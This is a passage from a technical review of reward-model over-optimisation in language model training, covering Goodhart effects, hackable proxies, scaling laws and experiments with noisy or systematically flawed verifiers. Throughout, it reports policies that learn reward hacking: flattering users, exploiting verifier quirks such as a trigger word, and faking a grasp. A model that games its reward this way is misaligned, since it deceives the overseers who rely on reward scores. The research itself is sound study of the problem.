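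$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m.$$

When $a>b$, the fraction is positive, so more selection helps whatever the covariance. The correlation among the survivors still falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination *benign* because the score becomes less informative but the goal keeps improving.

That is reassuring only under joint normality, which doesn't hold for a classifier that works on ordinary outputs but fails on unusual ones.

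Their second case gives a strong Goodhart effect. True value is exponentially distributed, errors follow a power law, and very large errors occur mainly on outputs of very low value. The average true value then falls towards zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter, because in this model a lighter tail means that an error of a given size requires a lower true value. Selecting for high scores then selects more strongly for bad outputs. The result depends heavily on this link between value and error, which Majka and El-Mhamdi chose as an example and didn't measure in any real system.

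Neither case shows harm from light-tailed errors, but a light tail doesn't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true value. Even so, high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so the average value of the top scorers can't grow without limit. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the arithmetic gives 1, because the better outputs in the middle group need smaller errors to reach the same score.)

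Selecting for higher scores can do harm when the classifier's errors vary more on bad outputs than on good ones, because most of the highest-scoring outputs can then be bad. Suppose each score is the output's true value plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero. Half of all outputs are good, with a true value of +1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. Good outputs make up 76 per cent of those scoring above 1, 50 per cent of those above 3 and only 2.3 per cent of those above 5.

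Dependence also explains why the reweighting example went wrong although no score exceeded 4. If good outputs have a true value of 2 and bad ones 0, the only errors are the extra 4 points on 1 in 800 of the bad outputs. If 1 in 800 of the good outputs had the same bonus, errors would be independent of true value and the bonus would cancel out. Good outputs would then make up 99.9 per cent at $b=4$ instead of 6.3 per cent.

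If a pass-or-fail classifier makes any errors, they can't be independent of the true value, because it can only overrate bad outputs and underrate good ones.

### Probability scores and log-odds scores

Many classifiers return a probability between 0 and 1. Using it directly as the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because no output, however rare, can score above 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the change in the average score to at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ for a policy at a divergence of $D$ nats. For 0.0003 nats, that is about 0.012. But ordinary over-optimisation remains possible. Dividing every score in the reweighting example by 4 puts them all between 0 and 1, and the same collapse still happens, at four times the pressure.

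Some rewards use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit as the probability $p$ approaches 1. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula also use this scale, since the difference between two replies' scores is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely, one with $p=0.99$ and the other with $p=0.999$, and the KL penalty has $\beta=0.1$. If the reward is $p$, the optimal policy produces the second output about 9 per cent more often than the first. If the reward is the log-odds, it produces the second about 11 billion times as often. The log-odds reward therefore makes the policy depend heavily on the classifier's distinctions between near-certain verdicts, which are often its least reliable.

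An unbounded score isn't necessarily heavy-tailed. The log-odds exceed a large $t$ only when $1-p$, the probability the classifier gives the other class, is below about $e^{-t}$, so the tail depends on how often the base policy produces outputs with $p$ that close to 1. In the same comparison, a reward of $\log p$ favours the second output by only about 9 per cent, as $p$ does.

Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but warn that clipping rewards can introduce a new error. Financial returns, for example, really are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits. Clipping only the *average* reward doesn't work either. Once the average is near its ceiling, a policy does better by reducing its divergence, and with heavy-tailed errors it can do so while keeping the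 rare exploits that earn the reward.

### Can a proxy be safe under any amount of optimisation?

A proxy would be completely safe if raising it could never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ as a policy's expected true and proxy reward, the pair is hackable if some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

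$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because it never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen.

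That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. On average, the owner gets 1.5 points and the proxy gives 0.5. If the robot cleans only the attic, the owner gets 1 point and the proxy also gives 1, so the proxy scores the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. If you can adjust those frequencies slightly in every direction, and two rewards don't rank all policies identically, some adjustment raises one reward and lowers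 the other. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same expected reward, which is useless for training. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent this, because these sets still allow small adjustments in every direction.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies, provided the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs that extra condition. It also derives the impossibility result from a more general theorem, which applies to learned simulators as well as learned rewards.

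Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should therefore validate a policy trained on one before deploying it. But their definition counts a reward as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward, even when the loss is tiny and training is very unlikely to move from one policy to the other. In their example, a dishwashing robot's reward can overlook an elaborate policy that would solve climate change without making the robot dangerous. They call the definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

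*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a less demanding test. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy has to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The reweighting example fails even this test. Its scores have a 0.99 correlation with true quality under the base policy, but the policy that maximises them produces no good outputs.

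### The geometry of a decline, and when to stop

True reward usually improves before it gets worse, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

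In a simplified case, $x$ is how often a model's replies are accurate and $y$ is how often they flatter the user. Each ranges from 0 to 1, so the possible policies form a square. The true reward is $2x-y$, but the proxy is $2x+y$ because the reward model scores flattery as quality. Training starts with both at 0 and raises accuracy twice as fast as flattery until $x=1$ and $y=0.5$, where the true reward is 1.5. Accuracy can't go any higher, so training then moves along the edge of the square towards more flattery. This raises the proxy from 2.5 to 3 but lowers the true reward to 1.

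From any point inside the polytope, the true reward rises along the first stretch of the path as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Each time the path reaches a new face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$, training should stop as soon as

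$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. In the flattery example the angle is 53 degrees and the limit is about 1.79. The proxy rises at a rate of 2.24 on the first stretch and 1 along the edge, so the rule stops training exactly at the turn. If users had in fact liked flattery as much as the proxy assumed, stopping there would have given up a sixth of the attainable reward.

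The researchers tested this on small artificial problems such as grid worlds and randomly generated decision processes. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random one. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost less when the angle was small.

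In practice, a trustworthy value for $\theta$ is hard to find. A developer could estimate it from expert judgements, but the angle depends on how the two rewards compare across all states and actions, including those the base policy seldom reaches. An estimate that is too high only makes training stop too soon, but one that is too low can lead to an outcome as bad as having no stopping rule. The rule also needs the frequency of every action in every state, which takes a lot of resources to estimate for large problems.

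### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

An error affects training only if the learning algorithm responds to it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the family of methods that developers mostly use to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods raise the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest version, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that controls its probability. The logit changes at a rate of

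$$\pi(y)\,\big(s(y)-\bar s\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. The factor $\pi(y)$ makes rare outputs slow to learn. If you treat each kind of output in the reweighting example as a single output, the good outputs' logit at first grows about 89 times as fast as that of the accepted errors, even though the errors score twice as much.

Two types of error are therefore usually *benign*. A bad output whose score is wrong but still below the initial average generally doesn't gain probability. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, but only for a limited time. For a fixed tolerance, Shang and colleagues can guarantee this only for outputs whose initial probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as training continues. With features of length 1, each extra unit of training time divides the threshold by about 22,000. A long enough run can therefore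 produce wrongly accepted outputs that a short run would rarely produce.

*Harmful* errors include the familiar case where a bad output scores higher than the best one. A bad output with a middling score can also do harm if the policy starts out much more likely to produce it than the best output. The policy then learns to produce the bad output nearly every time, at which point the gradient almost vanishes and progress stalls.

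Some errors are beneficial because they prevent the same stalling. In one experiment, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Trained on these true values, the policy settled on the mediocre output and stagnated. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They prove that such an error can avoid an arbitrarily long delay if the initial policy produces the best output rarely enough.

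All of these proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. The proof about beneficial errors also assumes that the outputs have no features in common, so that learning one has no direct effect on another's logit. This assumption is the least likely to hold for a language model, because related replies share most of their wording and a policy that learns to flatter in one reply becomes more likely to flatter in others. An exploitable error that follows a general pattern can therefore spread faster than one would expect from how rare any single output is.

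Experiments with language models support part of the theory. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success let it learn both. There were exceptions, including cases where half credit worked and rewarding only full success failed.

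They also tested whether the theory helps predict which reward models train well. They trained four language models against 13 reward models and adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes on replies scoring below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

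## How does over-optimisation of learned reward models scale?

In theory, the damage from optimisation depends on how a classifier's errors are distributed. Developers seldom know this distribution, but they can measure how much a policy improves before it gets worse. Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements in 2022, and many later experiments copy their design.

In place of people, the team used a gold-standard reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they labelled the one this gold model scored higher as the preferred reply. They used 90,000 of these labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold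 model's.

The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. If $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ is the square root of the divergence from the base policy, and the base policy's average gold score is 0, these curves fit the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to each experiment, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal effects.

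The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, which nobody would reach by accident. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Without a penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the fitted curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. A run that continued for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would therefore lose its whole gain, if the formula still held that far out.

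Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d=0$, because its slope there is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

Both curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As a proxy with 12 million parameters picked from more and more replies, the gold score of its pick rose, fell and rose again. The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 replies, but from 100 it picked a reply about a tornado. It scored that reply nearly four times as high as "A sponge", while the gold model scored it well below average.

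### The effects of model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. At least in this setting, a developer could therefore train a few small reward models and predict the peak gold score for a larger one.

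More data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and found little difference in over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Larger policies could still behave differently.

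A KL penalty made the policy settle closer to the base policy, but at a given divergence the gold score was the same as if training had been stopped there without a penalty. The proxy score at that divergence was higher with the penalty, so a developer would see a larger improvement even though the gold score was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

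### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which starts from the exact solution under a KL penalty, $\pi^*\propto\pi_0e^{r/\beta}$, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The developer can then train the policy directly on people's preferences by raising the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, with the policy acting as its own reward model.

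Training a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, can still lead to over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC. They used GPT-4 as the gold standard, having it compare each summary with one from the dataset. For all three methods, the trained model's win rate rose and then fell as the model diverged further from its starting point. The runs with the loosest limits on divergence peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the training data.

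Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't distinguish between Gao's two curves. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Gao found that policy size made little difference, but here a larger policy is also a larger reward model, which may explain the apparent conflict.

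Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, and the data contain two conflicting labels: one prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A. The training loss depends only on how likely A is relative to B. A policy that splits its replies evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so can one that almost always gives C, which no labeller has seen. Real preference data leave far more replies unconstrained.

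### A limit set by both data and divergence

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. They prove that the gain in average true reward over the base policy, $\Delta$, obeys

$$\Delta\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence in nats, and $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, so the formula measures gains in units of the ordinary spread in quality. $p$ is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt, which serves as a proxy for how well comparisons collected on some prompts carry over to others.

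The proof uses a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them available. The base policy chooses among these without information about their rewards, while the optimised policy can use the comparisons.

The limit from divergence comes from an inequality that holds for every positive number $t$:

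$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the square root in Gao's curves.

The limit from data follows from counting the responses that were compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are available for a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ available responses that were compared, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing none of them.) The argument doesn't depend on how the reward model learns, so under these assumptions no training method can exceed the limit.

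Suppose $p=0.001$ and the divergence budget is very large. With 300,000 comparisons, $2pM=600$ and the ceiling is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log 601}\approx3.58\,\sigma.$$

With 3 million comparisons it is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log6001}\approx4.17\,\sigma$. Ten times the labelling cost buys a ceiling about 17 per cent higher.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that get within a constant factor of the limit, but their guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}\ge4$. At $p=0.001$ that means at least 8 million comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't show that the limit can be approached in either of the cases above.

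To test the formula on real models, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and up to 300,000 in total. For smaller datasets, they used fewer prompts. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each, using best-of-n or exponential reweighting, and recorded the highest average gold score at any level of optimisation pressure.

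The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a curve of that form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80 per cent for $\sqrt M$ and 57 per cent for $M$ itself. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 98.9 per cent for the middle proxy and 97.2 per cent for the largest. When the gold model's labels included realistic noise, which reversed about a third of them, these figures fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent.

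These results clearly show that the returns to data diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when labels were noisy. Statistical tests favoured the square root under both methods only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The height and slope of the fitted curves were also free parameters, so the experiment tested how the gain grows with data, not the size of the ceiling. It involved no policy training, since best-of-n and reweighting both use replies the base policy has already produced. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

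### Choosing a divergence budget

The formula suggests limiting divergence to about $\log(1+2pM)$ nats. Below that, the policy leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and above it, extra divergence can't raise the ceiling. For $p=0.001$, the limit is 6.4 nats with 300,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 3 million. These limits correspond to about 1,600 and 16,000 draws in best-of-n sampling, so the number of draws can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

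Nobody can look up $p$ for a real dataset, and a tenfold mistake about it shifts the budget by 2.3 nats, so it is safer to use the formula for comparisons. For example, a developer who has found the best budget for one dataset by careful checking could raise it by at most about 2.3 nats after collecting ten times as much data of the same kind. Even that increase may be too large, because the budget at which Aouad and colleagues' construction guarantees further gains grows only half as fast.

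The theorem also doesn't imply that going over the budget does harm. In the theorem's construction, the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given all the labels. Optimising harder against this ideal proxy never lowers the average true reward; the gain levels off. The fall in Gao's experiments must therefore come from something the ceiling leaves out, such as a reward model that gives confident scores to responses its training labels give no information about. How steep the fall is depends on the reward model, so a developer still has to measure it.

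### The gold standard is a classifier too

All of these experiments use another learned model, the gold model, as the standard for a good reply. The usual defence is that the gold model is much larger than the proxies, just as people's judgement is presumably more complex than any reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its 7-billion-parameter gold model this way, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar argument about imitating a "human" reward model too complex to copy exactly.

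The defence is reasonable for studying how a small model fails to imitate a large one. It doesn't help with mistakes that both models make, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error both models share, and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Among replies that the proxy scores 3 points above average, the gold score is 2 points above average and true quality only 1. An experimenter relying on the gold score would report twice the real improvement, so shared errors make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

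Gold models make many mistakes. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2 per cent of human preferences in its validation data, although some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent labellers. In the riddle about holes and water, Gao's gold model scored a reply about a pothole higher (0.55) than "A sponge" (0.48).

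A gold model can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used them to train story-writing policies. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a gold judge with 32 billion parameters. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a gold-judge rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run, while the policy trained with the matching verdict-only judge reached 961.

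This result is weaker evidence than it looks that test accuracy is a poor guide to a reward model's value in training, because the gold judge could share the winning judges' preferences. The gold judge came from the same model family as the other judges, gave verdicts without reasoning, and was trained with the same supervised method as the winners. A small follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive, and Raychev and colleagues avoid presenting the ranking as a result about human opinion.

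There is much less evidence from human judges. Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies in *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois and colleagues, as also showing over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says such studies are uncommon because human evaluation is expensive and can't supply numerical scores quickly enough to follow a training run. Its "realistic" experiment used GPT-4o instead of people. Human judges can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

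### Tests with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems don't need a gold model, because a program can check the answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used each of six public reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. As n increased, best-of-n performance improved steadily in some cases, levelled off in others and sometimes rose and then fell. The falls can't be an artefact of a flawed gold model, because none was used.

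The scores also show why it happens. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, so the very highest scores can go to wrong answers. If both sets of scores are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c<\sigma_w$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

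$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

draws. If right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average −1 with a standard deviation of 2, that is about 7 draws. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 raises it to about 3,000. A reward model's useful range can therefore depend on a modest difference in spread that its accuracy on pairs of answers would barely reflect.

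Best-of-n performance doesn't always rise and then fall. Yano and colleagues show that it can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Training runs with exact checks have also shown clear declines in true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy for 150 steps against deliberately weakened verifiers and scored every output with an exact one. With one weakened verifier, the proxy reward ended at 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.87, so the policy was capable of improving and the weakened verifier caused the decline.

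*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy on legal reasoning. Accuracy on a small held-out set fell from 50 per cent after 15 steps to 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45, while the proxy reward rose. Over the whole run, 141 of 320 test answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

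## Does the number of errors matter, or their kind?

A verifier returns only pass or fail. On problems with known answers, an experimenter can start with a perfect verifier and add errors at any chosen rate, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model. Several groups have done this to test whether the error rate determines how training turns out.

### What the error rates predict

Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right. Right answers pass at the true positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false positive rate (FPR), so the average reward is

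$$a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}=\text{FPR}+J\,a,\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. Suppose a verifier rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones. Then $J=0.9-0.2=0.7$, and the average reward is $0.2+0.7a$. If the policy's share of right answers, $a$, rises from 30 to 50 per cent, its average reward rises from 0.41 to 0.55, which is 70 per cent of the rise a perfect verifier would give.

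Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models on checkable problems. GRPO draws several answers to one problem and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant FPR, and the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is

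$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=\text{FPR}+J\,a.$$

For a problem that the policy gets right half the time, the example verifier gives a gap of $0.7/0.497=1.41$, compared with 2 for a perfect one. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100 per cent, and the errors only slow it down. At zero, a right answer is no likelier to pass than a wrong one, and training has no systematic effect. Below zero, accuracy falls towards nothing.

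Rad and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests as the truth and flipped the verdicts at random. The model started at 12.8 per cent accuracy on 594 other problems, and they averaged five runs for each setting:

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
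|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction. Every run stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly fast for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers that hit the length limit and score zero, which would push $J$ down further.

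The two verifiers with $J=0.3$ led to different results, and the early stage of training fits this difference better than the late stage. For a problem that the model solves 13 per cent of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 if the verifier's only errors are rejecting right answers and 0.7 if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. When 70 per cent of wrong answers pass, most of the variation in reward has nothing to do with correctness, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the remaining signal. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to how fast their equation approaches perfect accuracy late in training, but at that stage the equation predicts faster progress with the verifier that never rejects a right answer, and that verifier did worse.

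A KL penalty also changes the prediction. Random errors average out, so the policy earns on average 0.9 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the base policy's odds of a right answer by exactly $e^{J/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and a base policy that is right half the time, a perfect verifier leads to 88 per cent accuracy and the example verifier to 80 per cent. Longer training wouldn't close that gap. Rad and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy under GRPO with a penalty settles at a level that depends on $J$.

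### Flipping rewards at random

The best-known evidence that noise does little harm is in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed every reward for a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40 per cent of problems reversed, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.0 per cent, compared with a peak of 75.9 per cent without noise. At 50 per cent, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

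The result is better than the $J$ analysis would suggest. Reversing 40 per cent of rewards gives $J=0.6-0.4=0.2$, which should make learning about five times slower, but accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. Lv and colleagues think that many wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does some good. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases that often appear in careful reasoning. Accuracy still reached 70.2 per cent, but later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

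Another explanation is that the model could already do much of this mathematics and needed little training. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Spurious Rewards* (2026) in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. The survey also cites *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), which gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, so the Qwen model's training data probably included many of the problems.

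Memorisation may be only part of the explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models tolerate noisy rewards on tasks they are already good at, including some where contamination didn't seem to be the reason. Either way, the 72 per cent figure shows that a strong model can tolerate a lot of random noise on familiar problems, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has to learn something new from the verifier. Lv and colleagues' own Llama model tolerated noise poorly, and according to Gupta and Joshi it collapsed with 30 per cent of rewards reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

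### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In all these experiments the errors are *random*, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, so the policy can't do anything to attract an error. *Systematic* errors depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or the presence of a word. Only systematic errors can be exploited, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that property.

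The formula for the average reward shows why the distinction matters. If the policy changes slightly, its average reward changes by

$$J\,\Delta a+a\,\Delta\text{TPR}+(1-a)\,\Delta\text{FPR}.$$

With random errors, both rates stay fixed, so the policy can raise its reward only by being right more often. With systematic errors, it can also do so by increasing the FPR. Suppose a policy is right 20 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. $J$ is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, and the average reward is 0.24. If the wrong answers the verifier accepts are the ones that contain a particular word, the policy can raise its reward to 1 by always using that word, without getting any more answers right.

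Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this experiment with problems that involve adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They trained two models with various faulty verifiers and then measured true accuracy on 500 new problems:

| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
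| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
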